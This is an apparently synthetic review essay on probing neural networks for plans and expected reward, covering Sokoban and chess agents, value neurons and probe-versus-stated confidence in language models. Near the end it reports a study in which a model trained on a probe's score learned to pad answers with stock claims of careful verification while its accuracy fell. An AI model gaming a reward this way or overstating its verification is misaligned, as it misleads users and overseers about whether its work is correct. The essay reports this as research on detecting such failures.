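Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model, like the one MuZero searches. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because they wanted to test an agent without such a model. Their definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of simulated experience during training.

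A next-milestone probe provides evidence for the first condition at most. The agent that walks to the nearest object fails the second condition, however predictable it is. A network could also fail the third by computing a forecast of its own behaviour that improves its value estimate but does not affect its actions.

### A label for every square

Bush and colleagues tested the conditions on a Sokoban-playing agent, a DRC network of the same recurrent type that Chung and colleagues studied. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network updates all of these numbers three times before each action, and each update is called a *tick*. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

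They gave every square two labels:

- the direction of the agent's next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Either label can also be "never". If the agent will push a box three squares to the right, the box's current square and the next two have the label "right". Together, the labels map the routes that the agent and the boxes will take. Bush and colleagues took the labels from the agent's own later behaviour, whereas the Crafter study used an expert's.

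The smallest probes were linear and received only the 32 numbers for the square in question. With five classes, that makes 160 weights. Larger probes received a patch of 3 × 3 squares and had 1,440 weights. Baseline probes received the raw observation of the same squares. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Most squares have the label "never", so they used macro F1 instead of accuracy. Averaging their F1 scores for the five classes gives these results, with the range over the three layers:

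| Probe input | Agent's route | Boxes' routes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because it receives only the contents of a single square, while the network's activations for that square combine information from all over the board. The difference in F1 therefore shows that the network gathers this information and stores a forecast at the square it concerns. It doesn't show that the activations are more informative than the whole board. A convolutional network trained on complete boards would be a better baseline for testing that. When Bush and colleagues enlarged the patches to 7 × 7 squares, the baseline improved much more than the probes of the activations.

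### A different label would have hidden the routes

Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict which action the agent would take 1 to 10 steps later. These probes received all the activations in a layer and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the smallest route probes, but did only slightly better than the raw-observation baseline. Someone who had tested only for these future actions could easily have concluded that the agent didn't plan.

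The route map explains the difference because it shows where the agent and the boxes will go, but not when. If it shows routes for two boxes, it doesn't show which one the agent will push first. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't plan by storing a list of actions for the next ten steps. This fits Chung and colleagues' finding that a DRC agent's hidden states helped only moderately in predicting its next five actions, even with a much more powerful predictor.

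The next-milestone label in Crafter also depends on order. An agent's activations could encode that it will drink from a particular lake and mine a particular piece of coal, without making it easy to extract which comes first. A probe for the next milestone would then give uncertain predictions, even though the agent had represented both destinations. A probe trained on labels such as "the agent will mine this cell within 50 steps" could detect such a representation.

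The right label also varies between games. In Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, Bush and colleagues found little evidence of the route labels that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Trying several labels makes a chance success more likely, so researchers should test the label they choose on new episodes.

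### Does the agent form routes and evaluate them?

Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes develop through computation by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The network ran for 15 ticks while the board stayed the same. The route probes' macro F1 rose over these ticks in all three layers. A network without memory would have produced identical activations at every step, so its probe scores couldn't have changed.

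Bush and colleagues treat macro F1 as a measure of the plan's quality, but it only measures agreement with what the agent did later, so it would also rise if the agent settled on a route that made the level unsolvable. They also trained the probes on activations from the last of each step's three ticks. The probes may do worse on the other ticks partly because the activations there differ from those used in training. Comparing only every third tick avoids this problem.

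They also saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps, up to 50 million, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when it had five steps to think. Copies with higher probe scores gained more from the extra time. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because many things improve together during training. A more informative result is that copies whose routes improved more *during* the thinking steps also tended to solve more extra levels.

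A separate set of levels tested whether the agent takes distant consequences into account. Each had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the first box onto its target, blocked the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridors without thinking steps, but needed three steps to do so with the longest. This fits a search that extends back from the far end. However, the network's convolutions mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, so information from the far end may simply take longer to arrive through a longer corridor. The delay alone therefore doesn't show that the agent compared alternatives.

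Most of the evidence for evaluation consists of individual examples from handmade levels. In one, the probes first showed a short route that would have trapped the agent on the wrong side of a box, then, a few ticks later, a longer route that worked. In another, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them going to a different target. When Bush and colleagues added or removed walls during an episode, the routes adapted in several examples, though one box kept its old route after a shortcut opened. The researchers don't report how often such corrections happen, so this study supports the second condition less well than the other two.

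Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, strengthened the case by examining how the network computes its routes. They used a separately trained DRC agent with the same numbers of layers and ticks, and found that they could read its routes without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The weights between these channels build routes as follows:

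1. The encoder marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other weights extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes turn mainly where they can't continue.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase its last few squares, which allows an alternative to develop.
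4. Conflicting routes suppress each other, and the one with the strongest activations remains.

Step 3 is a form of evaluation because it removes routes that are predicted to lead to a collision. It is simpler than MuZero's search, which estimates how good each simulated position is. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four other training runs. They also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which let the agent solve a single level of 40 × 40 squares, a striking result given that it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

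### Changing the routes

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the agent did. If $g_{x,y}$ is the vector of activations for a square and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for class $k$, they replaced

$$g_{x,y} \quad\text{with}\quad g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Each set contained 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and one direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors scaled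 to a similar length.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and for the agent's route, the standard deviation of their success rates across the five sets was more than 30 percentage points. Disturbing the activations along the short route can apparently be enough to push the agent onto the long one. But disturbance alone doesn't explain most of the probe vectors' success, especially for the box routes in layer 3. The direction vector affected only the start of the long route, and the agent completed the rest by itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded map also changed to the long route.

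Another experiment replaced thinking time with an inserted plan. The agent failed all 200 levels in a new set with blocked corridors when it had no thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when it had them. Adding a vector for "the agent steps into the corridor" let it solve levels without thinking steps. This agent vector was highly successful in layer 2, where a vector for pushing the obstructing box aside worked no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box vector worked better than the agent vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned routes in or just after layer 2. If so, the inserted step into the corridor conflicted with the plan to block it, and the network corrected the box's route.

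In the first of two tests, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current image. Doing this to the 59 route channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels explains only part of the difference.

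Second, they tried to make the agent take a different next action. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% for vectors from box-route probes. For the agent's own route, changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe vectors. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the fact that the agent-route channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, while the test also included times when it was. A probe that predicts well can therefore provide a poor vector for changing behaviour.

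Bush and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per step. Probes predicted box routes slightly better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but interventions to change those routes worked much better in layer 6. Layer 8 may contain a copy of a decision the network has already made.

### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a larger network that nobody designed for route planning on a grid. It is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. They tested the network without the search. The network is a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately. It learned from self-play, with the search's move counts as its training target, so its training signal included the results of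 explicit planning, an important difference from PPO on Crafter.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were hard to solve without considering future moves, and looked for information about the third move of the winning line, which is the player's second. They ran three tests:

- They made a small change to the position and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network's run on the original position. Copying the third move's destination had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move.
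- They cut the attention link that carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. This also had an unusually large effect.
- They trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations.

They concluded that the network looks ahead "in certain states", which is a narrower claim than that it plans. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines at once. The network looked much further ahead in some positions than in others.

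The network can also find a winning line but play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the policy head to each layer's activations to see which moves ranked highest at that layer. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked highest at a middle layer but not in the final output.

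The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could predict the future moves of the winning line, and interfering with them lowered the remaining probability of the correct first move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it played. The late layers tended to favor safe moves over sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations against this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

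This complicates the third condition, because the winning line influenced the output without determining it. It also shows that predicting a plan is different from predicting behaviour. In these puzzles, the winning line would count as an error for a probe trained on the moves the network actually played, even though the activations contained it.

Sandmann and colleagues also measured the entropy of the move probabilities at each layer. It stayed roughly constant, so the network did not become more confident, even though the ranking of the moves changed almost completely between the middle layers and the output. These probabilities come from the policy head, not a probe, but the result is a reason not to treat rising confidence as a sign of planning.

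### Subgoals in sequence models

The tests so far concerned moves and routes. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to a next milestone. In their tasks, an expert has to visit coloured locations in a given order while ignoring others. They trained sequence models to predict the expert's actions in a grid world and in a simulation of a four-legged robot. The models never received the goals.

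In the grid world, linear probes were trained to predict which subgoal the expert was heading for. The probability they assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the episode went on. It also rose with depth up to about the fourth of six layers, then stayed high.

This is the most direct measurement of a probe's confidence in this group of studies, but the rise in confidence has a simple explanation that doesn't involve planning. The model can't know at first where the expert is going, and each step the expert takes provides more evidence. An observer with no plans of its own would become more confident in the same way. But the uncertainty of a PPO agent that chooses its own destination need not come from a lack of evidence about someone else.

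Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could make a model pursue a chosen subgoal. For each subgoal they trained a matrix $U$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Switching these matrices on in the right order let the models solve longer tasks with new combinations of subgoals at a high success rate. The matrices worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still predict the subgoal from the last layer. Changing the subgoal there is presumably too late, because the network has already converted it into an action.

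Kobayashi and colleagues trained these matrices, which are not probe vectors, on the correct subgoals to produce the right actions. The matrices' success shows that the models can carry out a subgoal when someone imposes it, which is weaker evidence about how the models choose actions on their own.

### Attempts to repeat the Sokoban findings

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* adapted the Sokoban method to two agents in a small grid world. Each agent has to pass through one of three corridors without colliding with the other, and it isn't given the other's destination. A probe of one agent's activations predicted the other's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start, which is about chance, and 0.903 by step five.

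Adding the probe's vectors to the activations didn't change the agent's longer-term behaviour. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor shifted the immediate action probabilities more than a random vector did, and only by a factor of 1.35. As with the failed steering of the Craftax agent, the vector may have been the wrong one even if the agent uses the information. The high F1 could also come simply from the other agent's position, which by step five may show which corridor it is heading for. The post has no raw-observation baseline to test this. The two agents shared one network, so what looks like a prediction of the partner may partly come from information the network encodes about its own behaviour.

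Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used Bush and colleagues' Sokoban study to test automated research. They gave language-model agents without internet access a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. They had divided the study's results into 11 findings beforehand. Their research system, Station, recovered 75.8% of these on average over three runs. It did better on probing than on interventions, and it didn't discover that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends of a route. Four other set-ups recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, which Du and Chung attribute partly to unsuitable probe labels chosen early on.

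This only modestly supports the original findings, because Chung co-wrote both papers and a language model judged whether each finding matched. The language models may also have learned about the 2025 paper in training, but other set-ups used some of the same models and did poorly, which suggests that this knowledge alone wouldn't have been enough. An independent replication would train new Sokoban agents and repeat the interventions. Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to doing this.

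### What confidence should do in a planner

These methods suggest a better use for a next-milestone probe. Instead of measuring its confidence once, a researcher could change something and see how the probabilities respond. Here is what to expect from a calibrated probe:

| Change | Reactive agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| More ticks while the world stands still | No change without memory. With memory, the probabilities may settle, but not more slowly when consequences are further away. | Accuracy and confidence usually rise together, and more slowly for longer problems. |
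| A distant goal moves, or a wall blocks the route to it | The probabilities change only if the change affects something the agent's rules depend on. | The probabilities shift to another milestone before the agent reaches the obstacle. |
| Activations for one destination become stronger | The next action may change, but the agent doesn't check whether the route works. | The agent follows a complete new route, and abandons it if it is impossible. |

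None of these results would be conclusive alone, because a reactive agent with enough learned rules can respond correctly to any change that resembles its training. The tests are therefore most informative in unfamiliar situations, such as the Sokoban levels where walls appear halfway through.

A planner's confidence also doesn't have to rise steadily. It may fall when the agent discovers its route is blocked and rise again once it finds another. If two routes are equally good and the agent chooses between them at random, confidence should stay near 50% however long the agent thinks.

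A calibrated probe of later behaviour can also give a plan a low probability when the network clearly represents that plan, because the agent may still change it. Suppose that after three ticks the activations contain a definite short route in each of 100 levels, but the agent goes on to reject that route in 60 of them. At that point, the probe should give the short route a probability of only 0.4. To distinguish the current plan from later changes to it, a researcher could stop the extra ticks at different points, let the agent act immediately, and record what it does.

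The probe also needs recalibrating at each tick, because a rise in confidence might otherwise come only from activations that grow larger over time.

Interventions with a probe's own vector need special care. Adding $\alpha w_k$ to the activations changes the probe's score for class $k$ to

$$w_k \cdot (g + \alpha w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \alpha \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The score always rises, whether or not the network uses the information. If $w_k$ has length 2 and $\alpha = 1$, it rises by 4. With two equally likely classes and the other score unchanged, this raises the probability from 50% to 98%. Confidence measured on the edited activations is therefore meaningless. The researcher should measure it in a later layer or at a later step and compare it with what the agent does next. If the probe gives "drink" 70% after such changes, the agent should drink next in about 70% of those cases.

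None of the planning studies described here appears to have made this comparison. Bush and colleagues scored their probes by macro F1, Taufeeque and colleagues used AUROC, and Kobayashi and colleagues report a rising true-label probability. None of these metrics measures calibration.

Sokoban would be a good place to start because it has almost no irreducible uncertainty when the agent always takes its most probable action. Any remaining uncertainty in a calibrated probe must come from unfinished computation, information missing from the activations it reads, or the probe's own limits. Reliability diagrams for each of the 15 ticks would require little beyond the probes and episodes Bush and colleagues already used.

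### Applying the tests to the Crafter agent

Moon and colleagues' PPO agent has no memory, so letting it stand still gives it no extra time to plan, but it might still plan within a single pass through its network. Bush and colleagues also tested a memoryless Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for the boxes' routes improved up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's route improved up to about the sixteenth. Changing the routes represented in early layers redirected the agent, so a network can apparently build a route across its layers in a single pass. The Crafter encoder is much shallower and has fewer layers in which to do this, but a researcher could test for it by comparing probes of successive layers.

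Interventions on the Crafter agent's latent representation $z$ would be a poor test. The policy head is a single linear layer, so its action scores are $W_\pi z + b_\pi$. Adding a vector $v$ changes them to

$$W_\pi(z + v) + b_\pi = (W_\pi z + b_\pi) + W_\pi v$$

The extra term $W_\pi v$ is the same in every state. If $v$ raises the odds of "move left" when the lake is on the left, it raises them by the same factor when the lake is on the right. So no fixed "drink" vector added at this point can make the agent walk towards water wherever it is. To do that, the researcher would have to change an earlier layer, where the network can still combine the destination with the positions of things on the screen.

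A probe of $z$ could also miss a plan. If the network had chosen the lake in an earlier layer and kept only "move left" in $z$, the next-milestone probe would have low confidence even though the agent had planned its route.

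## Probes for expected reward in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its reasoning and then its answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The state $s_t$ is the problem plus the first $t$ tokens of the response, and each action adds a token.

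With a single reward at the end and practically no discounting, the value of an unfinished response is a probability:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_t] = P(\text{the final answer will be correct} \mid s_t)$$

The value has only one meaning here, unlike in Crafter, so researchers can train a probe to output it and check the probe's calibration. They can also easily restart from the same text many times and estimate the value as the share of continuations that give a correct answer.

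For a language model, the raw observation is the text so far. As with game agents, the activations can't add information to the observation, but they may make some of it easier to extract, for instance by reflecting whether this particular model can recall a fact the question asks for.

### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained value probes on several open models, including versions of Qwen-2.5 trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each probe takes a model's *hidden state*, the vector of activations that one layer computes at a token, and outputs a single number. The probe has one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

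They trained the probe by *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each estimate with the next one instead of comparing them all with the final reward:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}), \qquad \delta_{T+1} = r - V(s_T)$$

Here $T$ is the last token and $\gamma$ is 0.99999. Training minimises the sum of squared errors. Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question.

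Minimized exactly as written, this objective distorts the probabilities. Suppose half of all responses take a step that always leads to a correct answer, and the other half take a step that always leads to a wrong one. The true values are 0.5 before the step and 1 or 0 after it, but the sum of squared errors is lowest when the estimates are 0.5 before and 0.75 or 0.25 after. Training code can avoid this by treating the later estimate as a fixed target. The distortion wouldn't change how these states rank, and Xu and colleagues report only ranking measures for the value probe, so their results don't show whether the probe was calibrated.

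The probe used the hidden state just before the model wrote its first token to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across four models and two benchmarks. In a separate test at the end of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues tested how many neurons the probe needed, where a *neuron* is one number in the hidden state. They ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC stayed roughly constant even when only 1% of the inputs remained. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons* and say these make up less than 1% of the total, although the strongest pruning they list keeps exactly 1%.

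A probe can predict expected reward from a small set of neurons even if other neurons also hold that information. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the probe did with a random 1% of neurons, which would show whether the selected ones are more informative. They note that expected reward is a single number, so a few neurons could represent it in principle.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model uses these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero while the model solved problems from MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Its accuracy with no neurons zeroed was 75.2%. For comparison, they also zeroed random neurons and neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most to its output.

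| Layer | Value neurons zeroed (%) | Random neurons zeroed (%) | Wanda neurons zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

The selected neurons clearly matter for solving these problems, but that doesn't show that they matter because they represent expected reward. They might do something else that the model needs.

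Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out with other tasks. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but hardly changed it on two tests of factual recall (from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%). But mathematical solutions are usually much longer than factual answers. If the damage caused a fatal error at one token in 1,000, it would ruin 39% of 500-token solutions but only 1% of 10-token answers. A fairer control would be a long task that doesn't depend on estimating success, such as copying or reformatting a text.

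The paper's conclusion treats the link to reward as confirmed, but the section on these experiments calls them preliminary. That section names two possible confounds: probes trained on different responses might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. There is some evidence against the second. A probe trained the same way to predict the next token selected almost entirely different neurons, and zeroing those did no harm. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent preregistered replication but don't report its results.

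### Changes in expected reward

A second probe predicts how much each paragraph of a response changes the chance of success. To make the labels, Xu and colleagues had the model complete the response several times from the end of each paragraph. If 25% of the completions that start just before a paragraph are correct, and 75% of those that start just after it are, the label is about +0.5. They call the neurons this probe relies on *dopamine neurons*, by analogy with brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In their examples, the activation of one such neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake.

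On average, the probe's predictions are only weakly related to the labels. Across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean rank correlation was 0.28, even though Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs with a change of more than 0.3. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15. Noise in the labels probably contributes to the weak correlation. If the true success rate stayed at 50%, the rate measured from 16 completions at each point would still change by more than 0.3 about one time in nine.

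The probe's input for a paragraph also depends slightly on later paragraphs, because Xu and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activation using its mean and standard deviation over the whole response.

They also used the probe to guide the model, which wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for the alternative method with the highest average. Compared with the best alternative for each model, the probe was ahead by only 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points. The scores were therefore somewhat useful for choosing among continuations, but most of the advantage over the best alternatives came from one model.

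### Probe confidence and stated confidence

Users can also simply ask a model how confident it is. Several studies from 2026 compared the answer with a probe's probability.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. They trained a probe to predict whether each forecast would turn out correct. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, probed two reasoning models just before they answered factual questions. They trained their probes only on questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the expected calibration errors.

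| Model and test data | Same source as the probe's training data? | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, standard test set | Yes | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Forecaster, sports news | No | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Forecaster, Al Jazeera news | No | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Yes | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | No | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | No | 0.078 | 0.436 |
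| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | No | 0.075 | 0.661 |

The probe is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence in every row, though its errors mostly increase on new sources. On the standard forecasting questions, the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating correct from incorrect forecasts (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). However, stated confidences above 50% were too high, and forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time.

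Recalibration can fix that kind of error on familiar data. When Xi and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, its error fell to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. On the three new datasets, the same recalibration left an average error of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. This is the best evidence in these studies that a probe offers more than recalibrating stated confidence does.

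The probe was poorly calibrated on some tasks. Qwen3-14B answered only 6.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so always predicting 0% would have given a calibration error of 0.066, lower than the probe's. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were no longer reliable.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary mathematics problems and tested them on harder competition problems. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe had a higher AUROC than the best alternative (0.929 against 0.865), but the model's stated confidence, once recalibrated, had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

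A probe can also respond to changes in the input that the written reasoning doesn't reflect. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 23% of the cases where the stated probability changed by more than 5 percentage points, the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. In 78.5% of these cases, the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

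### Are the two kinds of confidence separate inside the model?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and how confident it claims to be. In the model they show in detail, the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles in every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

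The cosine alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. Perpendicular weight vectors can even produce strongly correlated scores. If the weight vectors are $w_a$ and $w_c$ and the activations have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance of the two scores is

$$w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c$$

This can be large when $w_a \cdot w_c = 0$, since activations tend to vary together.

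Miao and Ungar's interventions are more convincing, at least for stated confidence. They derived a vector for high confidence by comparing activations from high-confidence and low-confidence responses to the same questions. Adding this vector to one model's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1%.

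The researchers also compared such difference vectors for accuracy and confidence. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The relationship evidently depends on the prompt and on how researchers define the directions, so the near-zero cosine between the probes isn't a fixed property of the model.

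### Baselines that read only the text

Long questions tend to be harder, so question length alone can predict success. For predictions made before the first output token, Xu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.67 for value neurons, 0.62 for question length, and 0.60 for a linear probe of the full hidden state. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than value neurons on both benchmarks, scoring 0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500 and 0.65 against 0.63 on ARC, a science test.

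The value-neuron figures also use the best pruning level for each case. If Xu and colleagues chose that level on the test data, the reported advantage over question length is somewhat too large. A value probe trained on MATH500 still did slightly better than question length on GSM8K (0.692 against 0.661).

Completed responses contain more clues, such as how often sentences check or abandon earlier work and where the final answer appears. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters working on hard mathematics problems. A text baseline using eleven such features reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while the probe reached 0.81 for both.

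The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for counting it as a real use of hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the baseline, so the score and the text features aren't interchangeable.

Text features may transfer to new datasets less well than the probe does. Xi and colleagues built a predictor from response length, hesitations, token probabilities and stated confidence. Its calibration error was 0.042 on TriviaQA, not far above the probe's, but averaged 0.332 on the three new datasets. These features are simple, though, and a second language model trained to predict success from the same text would be a stronger baseline.

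### What reinforcement learning changes

Language models seem to contain value-related information before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues selected the top 1% of value neurons in a base model and in two models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. Each trained model shared about 44–45% of its selected neurons with the base model, compared with 1% expected by chance. But if large activations influenced which neurons were selected, they could explain some of this overlap.

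A student project at Stanford suggests that training can make such information easier to extract. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They rewarded the model mainly for correct equations. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its next answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.904 before training and 0.980 after. A probe fitted to the model before training still reached 0.953 on the trained model, which means that much of the information was present in a similar form before training.

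By the end of its reasoning, the model has often written down the equation it is about to give, and a simple program could check that equation exactly. The near-perfect AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model predicted its success far in advance. However, the probe followed the model's current answer closely. When the model replaced a correct equation with a wrong one, the average output of a similar probe fell from 0.86 to 0.15.

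The Countdown probe also helped choose among answers to the same problem: picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Xi and colleagues found that their factual-question probe did no better at this than majority voting. It predicted which questions the model was likely to answer correctly, but its AUROC for ranking different answers to the same question was only about 0.65. One likely reason is that a model can check a Countdown equation but usually can't check a fact it remembers wrongly.

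### Using the probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the correctness reward with the probe's probability. They did this once starting from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and once from its predecessor.

| Starting model | Probe's average probability, start to end | Checker's average score, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on correct answers | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.32 |
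| Not yet trained with rewards | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.17 |

In both cases, the probe ended up predicting success with near certainty while the model got worse. The second model's responses show why. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. After ordinary training, 15% of responses contained at least three kinds, and these were correct more often than the others. After training on the probe's score, every response contained at least three kinds, and the phrases no longer had any real relationship with correctness.

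The probe was trained on responses in which a careful style and a correct answer tended to occur together, so rewarding its score encouraged the careful style but not correct arithmetic. Yeung and Ramaswamy also computed the probe's score from the activations of a copy of the model that they updated during training, so changes in those activations may have raised the score too.

They also tested whether the probe's direction affected behaviour. Before this training, adding the direction to the activations changed accuracy no more than adding random directions did. Afterwards, adding it at one strength gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random direction did, and they interpret this as the direction having become partly causal. But at twice the strength, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with a random direction. With roughly 100 starting points, each run once, the standard error of such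 a difference would be about 6 points, so the evidence for their interpretation is weak.

Limiting the probe's influence prevented the collapse. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's probability by the checker's score, the reward for a wrong answer was capped at 0.1, and accuracy stayed at least as high as with ordinary training. They ran the reward experiments only on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and one puzzle, so it isn't known how quickly a larger model would exploit such a reward.

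Xi and colleagues used a probe in training without using its scores as a reward. They had the probe score existing responses, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's score, and trained a base model to imitate the edited responses. For Qwen3-14B, the average calibration error of stated confidence on the three new datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113, with no loss of accuracy. The scores were fixed before training, so the model couldn't raise them by changing its style.

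### Plans before and after reasoning

In a 2026 study, researchers probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, for a plan rather than for success. The model had to reach a goal in grid worlds of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, choosing one move at a time with the whole grid in view. The researchers trained a transformer probe to predict the model's next ten moves from activations recorded before or after it reasoned about the current move.

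| Correct predictions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
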